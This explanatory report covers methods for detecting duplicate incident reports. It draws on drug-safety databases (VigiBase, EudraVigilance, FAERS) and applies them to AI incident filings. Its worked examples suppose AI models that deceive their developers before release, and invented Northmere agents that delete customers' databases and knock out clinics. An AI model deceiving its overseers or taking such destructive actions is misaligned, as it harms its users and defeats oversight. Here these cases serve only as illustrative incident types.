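Outcomes proved a weak guide to whether two reports describe the same case, because an unlinked follow-up often gives a newer outcome than the original report. The number of clinics affected by the Northmere outage would be similarly unreliable, since it rose from nine to eleven between filings.

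### When fields are not independent

Multiplying the ratios assumes that agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely, either among duplicates or among non-duplicates. This is often untrue. Fellegi warns that two records with the same female given name will almost certainly agree on sex, so counting both fields counts much of the evidence twice. Resnick (2017), in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, gives a less obvious example. First names and surnames both vary by ethnicity, so two different people with the same first name are more likely than average to have the same surname.

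Analysts assume independence mainly because they lack the data to do otherwise. Four fields that can each agree or disagree produce 16 patterns. Without the assumption, an analyst has to estimate 15 probabilities for duplicates and 15 for non-duplicates, instead of four for each group. Twenty true matches are far too few for that. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) notes that the full model usually cannot be estimated.

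In the AI example, suppose the two states added the model's name to their forms, with an *m* of 0.95 and a *u* of 0.10. Two reports that name the same model must also name the same developer, so agreement on both fields supports a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. Treating the fields as independent would inflate that ratio to 3.27 × 9.5 = 31, and a fully agreeing pair would be given a 97% probability of being a match instead of the correct 91%.

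The original four fields could have the same problem. If a faulty model causes several incidents close together, unrelated pairs with the same developer will often have similar dates too. If 10% of such pairs fall within a week of each other, instead of the 4% for all unrelated pairs, the ratio for agreement on the date falls from 20 to 8, and the probability for a fully agreeing pair falls from 77% to 57%.

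Internal use and incident type may also be connected, because a model that deceives its developer will often do so before release. If 90% of unrelated pairs with the same incident type also agree on internal use, that agreement adds no evidence that the reports are duplicates. With both connections, the probability that a pair agreeing on everything is a duplicate is 47%. About 21 pairs would agree on everything, and merging 11 of them would be wrong. The official could detect the connections by checking whether the dates in California's own list agree more often when the developers do.

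For VigiBase, Norén corrected the scores for drugs that doctors prescribe together and for drugs that commonly cause a particular reaction. Suppose drug B appears in 1% of all reports but in 40% of those that list drug A. If two reports agree on B alone, the agreement is worth about log₂(1/0.01) = 6.6 points. If they already agree on A, it is worth only log₂(1/0.4) = 1.3. vigiMatch subtracts the difference:

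Correction = log₂(share of reports with B among those with A / share of all reports with B)

For each drug or reaction, the program corrects only for the strongest such connection with an item it has already counted. It reduces the correction when few reports contain both items, because a strong connection in so few reports could be due to chance.

Such corrections are not always worth the trouble. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of record linkage, describes a comparison using pairs checked by hand. Allowing for connections between fields improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling records apart, but made little difference when they were good at it. The fields in California's and New York's laws are poor at telling records apart, so officials there should not assume the fields are independent without checking. Choosing different fields can also help. Splink's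 *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* warns against relying entirely on highly correlated fields, such as a city and its postcode.

### Blocking

VigiBase's 44 million reports form about 970 trillion pairs. The program vigiMatch compares about a billion pairs a second on a single large cloud computer, according to Barrett and colleagues, so scoring every pair would take about 11 days. To reduce the work, vigiMatch uses blocking, which means it scores two reports only if they share at least one active ingredient and at least one broad class of reaction, such as skin disorders.

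Blocking can also prevent false matches. A doctor may file two reports after one appointment because a patient has had two separate reactions. The reports agree on the patient, the date and the drugs, but vigiMatch never compares them if the reactions belong to different classes.

A pair outside the blocks cannot be found, however strong the other evidence. In his Los Angeles test, Winkler compared only the 249,000 of 400 million pairs that shared a census block and the first letter of the surname. He expected these to include more than 70% of the true matches, which could leave almost 30% outside. Fellegi therefore recommends blocking on fields that people rarely record wrongly.

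AI incident databases are small enough to compare every pair of entries, without blocking, if the comparison is simple. AIM's roughly 19,500 entries form about 190 million pairs, which the computer that ran vigiMatch could score in a fraction of a second. A language model takes far longer to compare two texts, which is a reason to shortlist similar entries first, as AIM does.

If the official in the state example blocked on the developer anyway, about 374 of the 1,200 pairs would remain, including nearly all the true matches. Any report that named no developer would drop out. The starting probability would rise from 1.7% to 5.2%, because every remaining pair already agrees on the developer. Adding the 1.71 points for that agreement would count it twice and raise the probability for a fully agreeing pair from 77% to 92%.

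### Setting the threshold

Fellegi and Sunter use two thresholds. A pair above the upper one is a link, a pair below the lower one is a non-link, and a person can check those in between. The analyst sets the thresholds by deciding how many wrong merges and missed matches are acceptable. Winkler restates their main theorem, which is that no other rule with the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs undecided. This holds only if *m* and *u* are correct for every combination of fields, so wrongly assuming that the fields are independent weakens the guarantee.

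In the AI example, an official who wanted to be 95% certain before linking two reports would need about 10.1 points. Agreement on all four fields gives only 7.6, so a person would have to check every possible match. Checking the 13 pairs that agree on every field is easy, but the other ten true matches are harder to find because they are among almost 1,200 pairs that disagree on at least one field.

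vigiMatch's original threshold was 37.5 points. Norén chose it by comparing the scores of known duplicates, which averaged 43, with those of 10,000 random pairs, which averaged −18.5. He assumed that about 5% of reports were duplicates and looked for the score at which a pair had a 95% chance of being one.

The 5% is a share of reports, not of pairs. With about 3 million reports in the database, the chance that a random pair matches is nearer to one in 60 million. A threshold of 37.5 is consistent with that chance. But the formula printed in the paper applies the 5% directly to pairs, which would give a threshold of about 16.

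The same confusion would be serious for AI incidents. Twenty of New York's 30 reports have a match in California, but only 20 of the 1,200 pairs are matches. An official who started from 20 in 30 instead of 20 in 1,200 would calculate a 99.7% probability that a fully agreeing pair is a match, when the correct figure is 77%, and might link the pair without checking.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre later replaced the calculated threshold with the average score of known duplicates because, Barrett and colleagues report, the calculated threshold was unstable and tended to rise over time. The new threshold is simple and stable, but about half of the known duplicates will score below it if their scores are spread evenly around the average.

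The 2025 version learns the threshold from examples. A support vector machine, a program that finds the widest gap between two groups of examples, compares known duplicates with known non-duplicates and several million random pairs. It gives each piece of evidence a weight and flags a pair if the weighted sum is high enough. Drugs and vaccines have separate versions, and a mismatch in the patient's sex counts much more heavily against a pair of vaccine reports. Because the result is still a sum, a reviewer can see how much each detail contributed, and the centre can raise the threshold for greater precision or lower it for greater recall.

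vigiMatch rejects a pair with a high total score if the evidence from age, sex and the comparison of all dates is negative overall, even if the drugs and reactions match strongly. A similar rule would help with AI incidents. Northmere's two database deletions have the same developer, model and type of harm, but they happened 11 days apart and affected different customers. A program could link two reports only if the combined evidence from the date and the victim supported a match.

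### From pairs to groups

An analyst who wants to count incidents has to turn the flagged pairs into groups. The simplest method is chaining, which puts two records in the same group whenever a series of flagged pairs connects them.

A record that covers several incidents, such as AIM's combined entry on OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, can then put all those incidents in one group. A news entry about both Northmere's clinic outage and its deletion of the retailer's database would join those two incidents.

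VigiBase uses a stricter rule, complete-link clustering. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Deduplication through vigiMatch*, every pair of reports in a group must be suspected duplicates. The records of the outage and the deletion do not match each other, so they stay in separate groups and the count is correct. But the news entry can join only one group, so an analyst reading the other group would miss the entry's information about that incident.

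The stricter rule can also split records of one incident. Suppose four records describe the clinic outage, and the program has an 80% chance of flagging each of the six pairs, independently of the others. It will flag all six only 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. The other 74% of the time, complete-link clustering will split the records into at least two groups, and the analyst will count the outage more than once. Chaining would connect all four records about 97% of the time.

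The difference grows with the number of records. AIM's six plain duplicates of the Hugging Face attack form 15 pairs, and under the same assumptions the program would flag all 15 less than 4% of the time. Complete-link clustering suits VigiBase, where a wrong merge could hide a patient's reaction, but it could leave a widely reported AI incident with several records. An analyst could set aside the entries that cover several incidents, apply chaining to the rest, and then check any large groups by hand.

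The program scores each pair separately, so its decisions can also contradict one another. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) points out that three comparisons among four records often determine the result of the fourth. If California's first report matches two New York reports, and California's second report matches one of them, all four must describe the same incident. But the program may still score California's second report and the other New York report as a non-match.

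When neither list contains the same incident twice, an analyst can require one-to-one matches. *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study* (2023) explains that the basic method doesn't ensure this. An extra step therefore has to choose the best set of pairs in which no record appears twice.

Suppose Northmere's two deletions had happened three days apart, and the company had reported each to both California and New York. Any two of the four reports would agree on the developer, date, internal use and incident type. Both chaining and complete-link clustering would put all four in one group and count one incident. One-to-one matching would produce two pairs and correctly count two incidents, even if it paired the retailer's report from California with the insurer's from New York.

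The centre uses a completeness score to choose a master report for each group of suspected duplicates in VigiBase. The most complete report of an AI incident may not be the most accurate. A long early filing could list nine affected clinics when a brief amendment lists eleven. An analyst should therefore keep the whole group and take each fact from the most reliable report in it.

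## How well VigiBase's duplicate detection works

Two main studies have checked vigiMatch's results against human judgement. In the first, from 2014, national regulators reviewed the suspected duplicates that vigiMatch found among their own reports. In the second, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre compared the 2017 and 2025 versions. The 2017 version treated almost a third of one African country's reports as duplicates, apparently wrongly in most cases.

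### The 2014 comparison with national checks

Tregunno and colleagues ran vigiMatch on VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 as part of PROTECT, a European research partnership on drug safety methods. Regulators in the UK, Denmark and Spain then looked up the suspected duplicates from their own countries in their national databases. They judged whether each group of reports described one case and noted whether their own checks had already found the duplication.

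Those checks used fixed rules. For reports from patients and health workers, the British and Danish rules required the same suspected drug and one matching detail about the patient or reporter, such as age, sex or initials. Taken literally, these rules would flag reports about any two women with the same suspected drug. Spain's general rule was stricter, comparing the region, drug, reaction, sex, approximate age and approximate start date.

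| | UK | Denmark | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reviewed | 100 most recent | All 80 | All 276 |
| Confirmed or likely duplicates | 86% | 64% | 33% |
| Share of these that the regulator had missed | 60% | 38% | 89% |
| Related but not duplicates | 11% | 31% | 53% |
| Unrelated | 0% | 2% | 9% |

By these percentages, vigiMatch found roughly 150 groups of duplicates that the regulators didn't know about. According to Barrett and colleagues, the national checks had flagged some of these duplicates, but staff overwhelmed by false alarms had misclassified them. vigiMatch gave reviewers fewer pairs to check, and they judged those pairs more accurately. A rule that flags too many pairs can therefore lead reviewers to miss true duplicates that it flagged.

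Most of Spain's false positives were related reports, such as those about twins, patients in the same study, or two reactions in one patient. Spain's low precision therefore doesn't mean that vigiMatch was pairing reports at random.

The regulators reviewed only the groups that vigiMatch had flagged, so the study could not measure recall or show how many duplicates the national rules had caught and vigiMatch had missed.

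Only 51% of the 3.7 million reports contained enough information for vigiMatch to find a duplicate. The program tests this by scoring each report against itself, because if a perfect copy would score below the threshold, no other report can reach it. Of the reports from physicians, 66% passed, compared with 26% of those from consumers and 20% of those from lawyers. The duplicate rate of 2.5% for those years therefore does not cover the other 49% of reports.

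### What changed in the 2025 version

The centre had stopped using the older version on vaccine reports because it produced too many false positives. Barrett and colleagues made three main changes.

When both reports come from the same country, the program uses that country's reporting rates instead of worldwide rates. It still uses one worldwide estimate of how often duplicates disagree on a drug or reaction, because there are too few known duplicates to estimate this for each country.

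Dates from free text helped the 2025 version flag a pair of reports that the older version missed, about a death in a trial of drugs that prevent blood clots. Neither report gave the patient's age or sex, but their narratives had two dates in common. The reports also had a matching drug, a matching reaction and a reference number linking them, which together with the dates was enough to flag the pair.

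VigiBase's duplicate detection uses separately trained classifiers for drug and vaccine reports, so each can weigh the evidence differently. Many people who receive a particular vaccine are the same age, so a matching age is weaker evidence of duplication for vaccine reports than for drug reports.

Training these classifiers required many more examples. The older version had 282 known pairs of duplicates, and Barrett and colleagues labelled another 1,535 pairs, some as duplicates and some not. They found some of the new pairs by running existing versions of vigiMatch, so the training set probably contains too few duplicates of the kinds that vigiMatch tends to miss.

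### How the centre measured precision and recall

To measure precision, Barrett and colleagues fed each version random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100. A physician on the team labelled each flagged pair as duplicate, otherwise related or neither. To measure recall, they used about 11,000 pairs of confirmed duplicates from regulators in the United States, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK. They used half of these pairs while developing the program and kept the other half for the final test.

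| | 2017 version, drugs | 2025 version, drugs | 2025 version, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs compared | 22.2 billion | 20.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Precision (100 flagged pairs) | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| True duplicates found per billion pairs | 1.85 | 2.63 | 28.75 |
| Recall, lowest to highest test set | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

The billions of random pairs were necessary because a smaller test can miss a false positive rate that would be a serious problem in a large database. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Leveraging free text information to detect duplicates in COVID-19 vaccine AE reports* describes a separate program that found 73% of the 1,070 true duplicates in a set of over 500,000 pairs, with no false positives. But a database of one million reports contains about 500 billion pairs. If the program wrongly flagged one pair in a million, it would probably produce no false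 positives in the test but about 500,000 in the database.

The evidence that the 2025 version is more precise for drugs is weaker than the table suggests. With only 100 flagged pairs for each version, a 95% confidence interval for the 13-point improvement runs from about −1 to 27 points, if the two samples are treated as independent. The evidence for better recall is stronger, because the 2025 version found about 40% more true duplicates per billion random pairs and did better on every regulator's test set.

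The recall test favoured the 2025 version in one way. Most of the Dutch, Spanish and British pairs came from a field that records a report's earlier case number, and the 2025 version uses that field as evidence. Barrett and colleagues therefore repeated the test without this evidence, and the 2025 version still did better on every set.

The labels are also uncertain. A second member of the team labelled the same flagged pairs, and the two annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would agree on half the pairs by chance, a kappa of 0.67 means they agreed on about 84%.

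Some disagreement is unavoidable because the reports contain so little information. In their guideline, Barrett and colleagues tell annotators to choose a label "as if you had to place a bet". In one pair, both patients were male, and the reports shared three drugs and two reactions but gave no ages or dates. The two reports were practically identical, but the annotators lacked the evidence to call them duplicates, so the pair counted as a false positive. If some such pairs really are duplicates, the true precision is higher than 54%.

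Missing information also limits recall. National regulators often know much more about a case than they share with VigiBase, so even a person reading only the VigiBase reports cannot recognise some of the duplicates that regulators have confirmed.

Other errors came from the program itself. It missed a pair of duplicate reports about a man whose age was 48 in both narratives, because the age field of one report listed 42 or 43. The reports shared five drugs and three reactions, but the program's check on age, sex and dates rejected the pair, which the older version had found. In another case, the program corrected so heavily for drugs and reactions that often occur together that agreement on eight reactions and three products lowered the score.

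### The test in three countries

Barrett and colleagues also ran both versions on every pair of reports from each of three countries. They chose two African countries where the older version was known to produce many false positives, and a European country for comparison. For each version and country, the physician checked 15 randomly chosen flagged pairs.

| | African country A | African country B | European country |
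|---|---|---|---|
| Reports before deduplication | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| **2017 version** | | | |
| Pairs flagged | 42,933 | 1,969 | 30 |
| Reports left | 13,363 | 3,503 | 976 |
| True duplicates in the sample | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| **2025 version** | | | |
| Pairs flagged | 409 | 137 | 21 |
| Reports left | 18,756 | 4,243 | 987 |
| True duplicates in the sample | 6 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

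In African country A, the older version would have removed 5,679 reports, or 30% of the total, although none of the 15 sampled pairs was a true duplicate. The 2025 version would have removed 286, or 1.5%.

In one pair that only the older version flagged, two patients in an African country had the same reactions within a day of each other after taking the same three drugs. These drugs and reactions are uncommon worldwide, so the older version treated the match as strong evidence of a duplicate. But in that country, about one report in six mentions the reaction, and one in four mentions at least one of the drugs. The patients also differed in sex and had very different body weights.

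Mass treatment programmes can produce many similar reports, because clinics give the same drugs to many similar people at about the same time. The older version flagged 7.6 pairs in country A for every report it would have removed, compared with 1.4 for the 2025 version. This suggests that the older version was linking reports from large groups of similar patients.

A sample of 15 pairs is enough to show that the older version worked badly in country A. None of the 15 were true duplicates, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 22% for its precision. Six of the 2025 version's 15 pairs were true duplicates, which gives an interval of 16% to 68%. If the two versions were equally precise, all six true duplicates would fall in the 2025 version's sample less than 1% of the time.

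The sample cannot show which version found more of the country's true duplicates. If just 1% of the older version's 42,933 pairs were correct, it would have found about 430 true pairs, more than the 2025 version flagged in total, but a sample of 15 would have an 86% chance of including none of them. The European results are even less informative because the two versions differ by only two pairs.

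An analyst who relied on the overall precision of 41% would not have known that the method was almost useless in Country A. The country supplies only about 0.07% of the drug reports in the study. At the rate the older version flagged pairs from Country A, they would have made up only two or three of the 100 pairs in the worldwide sample.

Even so, researchers may delete every report the program flags. *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination* excluded 667,322 suspected duplicates, about 2% of all reports, from VigiBase data as of December 2022. The exclusion probably did little harm to a worldwide study of two cancer drugs, but the same step could badly distort a study of a treatment programme in country A. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre now tells users that flagged reports are only suspected duplicates and advises care with data from mass campaigns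 such as tuberculosis treatment.

### What carries over to AI incidents

A merged AI incident database could have the same problem with a source whose reports differ from the rest. AIM has about 19,500 entries, while California might receive six critical safety incident reports in a year. Suppose loss of control accounts for 1% of all records but half of California's. An analyst who compared two California loss-of-control reports using the overall rate instead of California's would overstate the odds that they are duplicates by a factor of about 50, and could merge two separate incidents.

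Six reports are too few to give a reliable rate for California. An analyst with access to the filings could pool California's reports with those from New York and Illinois, which use almost the same definition of an incident. The analyst should also check the matching separately for each source, because AIM's entries would dominate any overall measure of precision. For the smallest sources, a person can easily check every pair, since six reports form only 15 pairs.

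The short state filings could be as hard to match as the less informative half of VigiBase's reports. In the invented example of the two state lists, even reports that agreed on all four fields scored too low to be matched with 95% certainty. By vigiMatch's test, all of those reports therefore contain too little information.

In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) counted two blank fields as a match when they compared four drug safety databases. Their method reduced VigiBase from 42.4 million reports to 39.5 million, a cut of about 7%, and they acknowledge that such matching can discard genuine reports. The rule would be risky for AI incident reports, because two reports that gave only the same developer and date would match on every field even if they described different incidents.

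Human review can't make up for missing information either. The British, Danish and Spanish regulators could look up the original cases, but the VigiBase annotators had to guess. So officials who hold AI incident filings and can ask the developer are much better placed to confirm duplicates than researchers with anonymised data.

The VigiBase tests relied on confirmed duplicates, and nobody appears to have published a comparable set of matched records from different AI incident databases. AIID's record of the Hugging Face attack and AIM's six plain duplicates form 21 pairs, but all concern one incident. A program trained on them might just learn to match records that name OpenAI and Hugging Face.

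The 3,805 news reports in AIID's October 2024 data form at least 7,000 pairs that editors have assigned to the same incident. These labelled pairs could help train a program to match news articles, but would be less useful for confidential filings.

Confirmed matches between filings will accumulate slowly. Measuring recall to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires roughly 96 true pairs. If 20 incidents a year were filed in both California and New York, collecting that many pairs would take about five years, and with only six a year it would take 16.

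The two invented state lists are small enough for an official to check every pair, whereas VigiBase's analysts had to draw more than 20 billion random pairs to find 100 that the program flagged. Checking all 1,200 pairs in the state lists, including those that a program would never flag, would take 40 hours at two minutes each. The official could then calculate a program's precision and recall on those lists directly, except for pairs whose filings are too brief for anyone to judge.

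## Case numbers, narratives and reviewers in US and European drug databases

When two reports have the same case number, an official can match them without comparing ages, dates or descriptions. Drug regulators use case numbers, but these link only a small share of duplicates. So the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also has staff who check suspected duplicates, and the FDA, its US counterpart, has a program that compares written narratives as well as coded fields. AI regulators could use all three methods.

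### How a case number gets lost

Drug companies and regulators exchange case reports in an international format called E2B. Three of its fields hold numbers:

- the sender's own number for the report
- a worldwide case number, which the first sender assigns and later senders should keep
- a list of other numbers for the same case, including those from earlier transmissions.

Suppose a doctor in Lyon tells Alder, an invented drug company, that a patient developed hepatitis after taking its drug. Alder reports the case to EudraVigilance, the EU's drug safety database, and to the FDA. Birch, another invented company that sells the same drug, finds the case in EudraVigilance and also sends it to the FDA.

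| Report at the FDA | Sender's number | Worldwide number | Other numbers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's | FR-ALDER-417 | FR-ALDER-417 | None |
| Birch's, if it keeps the numbers | FR-BIRCH-902 | FR-ALDER-417 | FR-ALDER-417 |
| Birch's, if it enters the case as new | FR-BIRCH-902 | FR-BIRCH-902 | None |

If Birch enters the case as new, the two reports have no number in common, and the FDA has to compare their contents.

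Companies often copy cases in this way. Janiczak and colleagues found that 42% of the duplicates in their FDA sample came from other regulators' databases, compared with 11% of the non-duplicates. They partly blame an EU pilot that required some companies to monitor EudraVigilance from 2018. A company that found a rival's report there might have to send it to the FDA, which might already have it. The pilot ended in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), but companies still downloaded 6.4 million reports from the database that year.

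One case can also get two worldwide numbers without anyone making a mistake. If the doctor in Lyon also reports the hepatitis to the French regulator, and the regulator does not know about Alder's report, it will assign a second number. A number can link two reports only if the second sender knows about the first report. Similarly, an engineer who reported the Northmere outage to California could not quote the number of a filing she did not know about.

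When the European Medicines Agency merges the two cases, it gives the combined case a new worldwide number and lists the old ones. If another organisation copied the combined case without that list, the number on its copy would match neither original. The agency doesn't have to tell Alder and the French regulator that it considers their reports duplicates, so each might go on quoting only its own number.

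Researchers who use the public versions of the two databases have even less information for matching cases. *Reporting patterns of adverse drug withdrawal events using individual case safety reports* analysed 20 years of data from both. The FDA's data identify a case by a "primary ID" and EudraVigilance's by a "local report number", so researchers can't use either number to find the case in the other database.

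### How reliable the numbers are

vigiMatch, the program that looks for duplicates in VigiBase, also checks for number links. It links two reports if a number listed in one exactly matches the other's own number or worldwide number, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. In a preliminary investigation, Barrett and colleagues estimated the precision of such links at 0.76, so about one in four joined reports that were not duplicates. They therefore count a link as one piece of evidence in the match score and not as proof.

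Some wrong links occur because organisations number their reports in similar ways. Suppose Norway and Peru each have a report numbered 2023-10452. A later Norwegian report that lists this number will match the Peruvian report as well as the correct one. To avoid this, Barrett and colleagues accepted only numbers that began with one of 30 prefixes clearly identifying a country, such as "DE-" or "GB-". They don't specify whether the estimate of 0.76 was made before or after this change.

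They had the same trouble with the confirmed duplicate pairs that the FDA gave them for testing. They found 686 of these pairs in VigiBase by number, but warn that some may be the wrong reports because other countries use numbers like the FDA's.

With the prefix rule, the case numbers linked only about 65,000 pairs of reports. At the rates from its main test, the 2025 version of vigiMatch would find roughly a million true duplicate pairs among the 29 million reports studied. If 76% of the 65,000 links were correct, the correct links would equal about 5% of that million. The prefix rule probably also excludes some genuine links.

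The result was similar in the main test, where only five of the 200 pairs that the 2025 version flagged had a matching number. All five were true duplicates, but the program would have flagged them without the number.

### Reviewers and master cases in EudraVigilance

EudraVigilance held 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025. The extra reports are follow-ups to a case's initial report. Counting reports instead of cases would overstate the number of cases by 75%, before accounting for duplicates.

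EU law makes EMA responsible for procedures that ensure the quality of the database, as the European Medicines Agency's *Detailed guide regarding EudraVigilance data management activities* explains. Companies and national regulators must help to find duplicates. The agency's guidance on duplicates describes the process as follows:

1. A program groups reports by country and by the patient's age and sex. It then calculates how much they differ in other details, such as the drugs and reactions.
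2. A person checks every suspected duplicate. Outside reviewers who notice one can email the case numbers to the agency.
3. If the information is thin or contradictory, the reviewer asks the sender or the original reporter for more. Cases stay separate unless the reviewer is certain.
4. The reviewer records the decision even if the cases are not duplicates, so that nobody has to repeat the work. New information about either case should prompt another check.
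5. If the cases are duplicates, the agency creates a master case.

The master case combines the information from the duplicates and lists all their case numbers. Analysts use only the master case when they look for safety problems. The originals stay in the database, flagged as duplicates and linked to the master, and can still receive follow-up reports. If Alder sends new test results, the results go to Alder's original case, and staff then update the master.

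Keeping the originals also preserves disagreements between them. Suppose Alder and the French regulator give different doses, and nobody can tell which is right. Staff can put one dose in the coded field and explain the conflict in the narrative. They shouldn't enter both in coded fields, because an analyst adding up the doses would count the drug twice.

EMA's guidance also allows a simpler method, in which one existing case becomes the master and the others become inactive. This suits organisations that enter most of their reports by hand. EudraVigilance receives reports electronically from many senders, and creating a new master lets its staff trace each report as it arrived.

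| EudraVigilance | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected duplicate pairs assessed | 190,689 | 205,187 | 202,820 |
| Master reports created | 105,033 | 52,661 | 106,666 |

The number of master reports doubled in 2025, although staff assessed slightly fewer pairs. EMA attributes this partly to a change that made its algorithm more precise, and partly to work on small groups of duplicates from Canada. Small groups produce more master reports for the same number of pairs. For example, three pairs can come from one group of three cases, which needs one master report, or from three groups of two, which need three. The rise is therefore not evidence that companies sent twice as many duplicates, especially as the 2025 figure is close to the 2023 figure.

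The EU has also reduced the number of separate filings. Since November 2017, companies have sent their reports to EudraVigilance instead of to national regulators, and EMA forwards them. EMA expected this change to reduce duplicates significantly, though not to eliminate them. In 2025 it forwarded 469,445 reports from companies and clinical trial sponsors to national regulators, and sent 658,743 reports to the World Health Organization.

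### Comparing narratives at the FDA

The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) shows why coded fields are often not enough to identify duplicates. Janiczak and colleagues took 237 sets of duplicates that FDA reviewers had confirmed and checked whether all the reports in each set agreed on seven items.

| Item | Sets in which all reports agreed |
|---|---|
| Country | 97% |
| Sex | 94% |
| Age | 89% |
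| Suspected drugs | 70% |
| Other drugs | 62% |
| Serious or not serious | 60% |
| Reactions | 29% |
| All seven | 16% |

A rule requiring all seven items to match would have missed 84% of these sets. Some of the disagreement came only from missing data. Janiczak and colleagues found the patient's age in the narratives of 72 reports whose age field was blank, which brought 34 more sets into agreement on age.

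They also used a language model to measure the cosine similarity of the narratives. The median was 0.87 for duplicate pairs and 0.48 for random non-duplicate pairs. A cutoff of 0.72 flagged 96% of the duplicate pairs and 6% of the non-duplicate pairs.

The random pairs made the task too easy, because most concerned different drugs. When Janiczak and colleagues compared only reports from the same safety review, the median for non-duplicates rose to 0.67. A cutoff of 0.76 then caught 92% of the duplicates but also 30% of the non-duplicates. A review with 281 reports contains 39,340 pairs, so a program using that cutoff alone would flag almost 12,000 pairs by mistake. Filings about several incidents at one AI company would probably cause the same problem.

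The FDA's own program combines the two kinds of evidence. Like vigiMatch, it uses Fellegi and Sunter's record linkage method, according to Barrett and colleagues, but it also extracts information from the narratives. In *Increased Confidence in Deduplication of Drug Safety Reports with Natural Language Processing*, Kreimeyer, Dang and colleagues (2022) tested it on 27 files, with a median of 281 reports each, that FDA reviewers had assembled to investigate particular safety concerns. The reviewers had already decided which reports were duplicates.

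On average, the program's recall was 0.71 and its precision 0.67. Both varied greatly between files, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.34. Some of this variation could come from files with few duplicates. If a file has only two duplicate pairs and the program misses one, its recall is 0.5.

The reviewers trusted the program and wanted to use it, and Kreimeyer and colleagues conclude that it can supplement human review. On these results, the program could not replace reviewers, because about a third of the pairs it flagged in an average file were wrong. Its scores aren't directly comparable with vigiMatch's 54% precision for drugs, because the FDA's program had full narratives and small files about one safety concern, while vigiMatch searched anonymised reports from the whole world.

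The FDA now applies its deduplication algorithm to all past and incoming FAERS reports, according to *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, an entry in the US health department's inventory of AI uses. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison because the public FAERS data leave out the narratives. AI filings in California and New York are confidential, so researchers would face the same obstacle there.

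### A shared number for AI incidents

AI filings could be modelled on these systems. The first authority to receive a filing about an incident would issue an incident number, and the developer would quote it in every later filing about that incident, including those to other authorities. Each filing would also list the other authorities the developer had notified and have separate fields for the different dates. The next table applies this design to the Northmere outage.

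| Field | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number | EU-7K4Q (newly issued) | EU-7K4Q | EU-7K4Q |
| Authorities already notified | None | EU | EU, California |
| Date of the incident | 3 March | 3 March | 3 March |
| Date Northmere traced it to its agents | 6 March | 6 March | 6 March |
| Date Northmere learned of the injury | 9 March | 9 March | 9 March |
| Date of filing | 10 March | 12 March | 20 April |

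An official could match the three filings immediately, even though the EU and New York received theirs 41 days apart. The prefix shows who issued the number and prevents the collisions that affected VigiBase. If the developer mistyped the number, an official could still see from the list of authorities that other filings existed, and the dates would help in finding them.

Filings should also have a field for related incidents, as E2B does. Northmere's two database deletions would then have different numbers, and each filing would list the other's number. An official who saw two similar descriptions would know that the company considered them separate incidents.

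When officials find duplicates that have no shared number, they could follow EudraVigilance and create a master record while keeping every original. Suppose California merges the engineer's report with Northmere's filing, but later learns that she was describing a different outage. If staff have kept both reports and recorded the reason for the merge, they can separate the two and correct the count. The office could also publish a list of merges and reversals so researchers could update their own copies. EMA already publishes a monthly list of reports that senders have withdrawn.

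The number would save a lot of work even if some developers forgot to quote it. In the earlier example of two state lists, an official without shared numbers has to find 20 matches among 1,200 pairs. If the official can find 18 of those matches by number, 22 California reports and 12 New York reports remain, leaving two matches to find among 264 pairs. At two minutes a pair, checking them all would take about nine hours instead of 40.

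A program would be less useful for those last two matches, because true matches are rarer among the remaining pairs. A pair that agreed on all four fields would have a 60% chance of being a match, down from 77%, so the official should check these pairs by hand.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

A shared incident number would most obviously belong in the OECD's reporting framework, which the OECD hopes countries will use for both mandatory and voluntary reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the framework's 29 items. They include neither a shared incident number nor a field for other authorities that have received a report. The only date field is for the "date of first known occurrence".

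Only seven of the 29 items are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's connection to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the name of the AI system and the developer are optional. Two reports with only the mandatory items could therefore be very hard to match.

The OECD seems to have left out a number because of how it chose the items. It started from four existing resources, including AIID and AIM, and kept items that appeared in at least three of them or added important information about an incident. Perset and colleagues mention that AIM's entries already have ID numbers, but each number identifies an entry in AIM, not an incident across several databases.

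Countries could still add a shared number, because the framework lets them adapt it to their needs. A submitter could also put a number under "additional information", although software would find it more easily in a field of its own. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their reporting now because doing so later would be costly. The same argument applies to incident numbers, because officials would have to match old filings by hand if the numbers were added later.

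### Objections to a shared number

A developer might worry that a shared number would expose confidential filings. A random number reveals nothing about the incident, but if California numbered its reports sequentially, a developer that received numbers 12 and 19 would know that the state had received six other reports in between.

Authorities would not need to exchange filings to use the number, because the developer would give the same number to each of them. This matters in California, where the law may not allow officials to send reports to New York. The list of authorities notified is more sensitive than the number. If Northmere's California filing named only the EU, an official might ask why New York was missing. That question would be inconvenient for Northmere but useful to regulators, because the company's New York filing was 39 days late.

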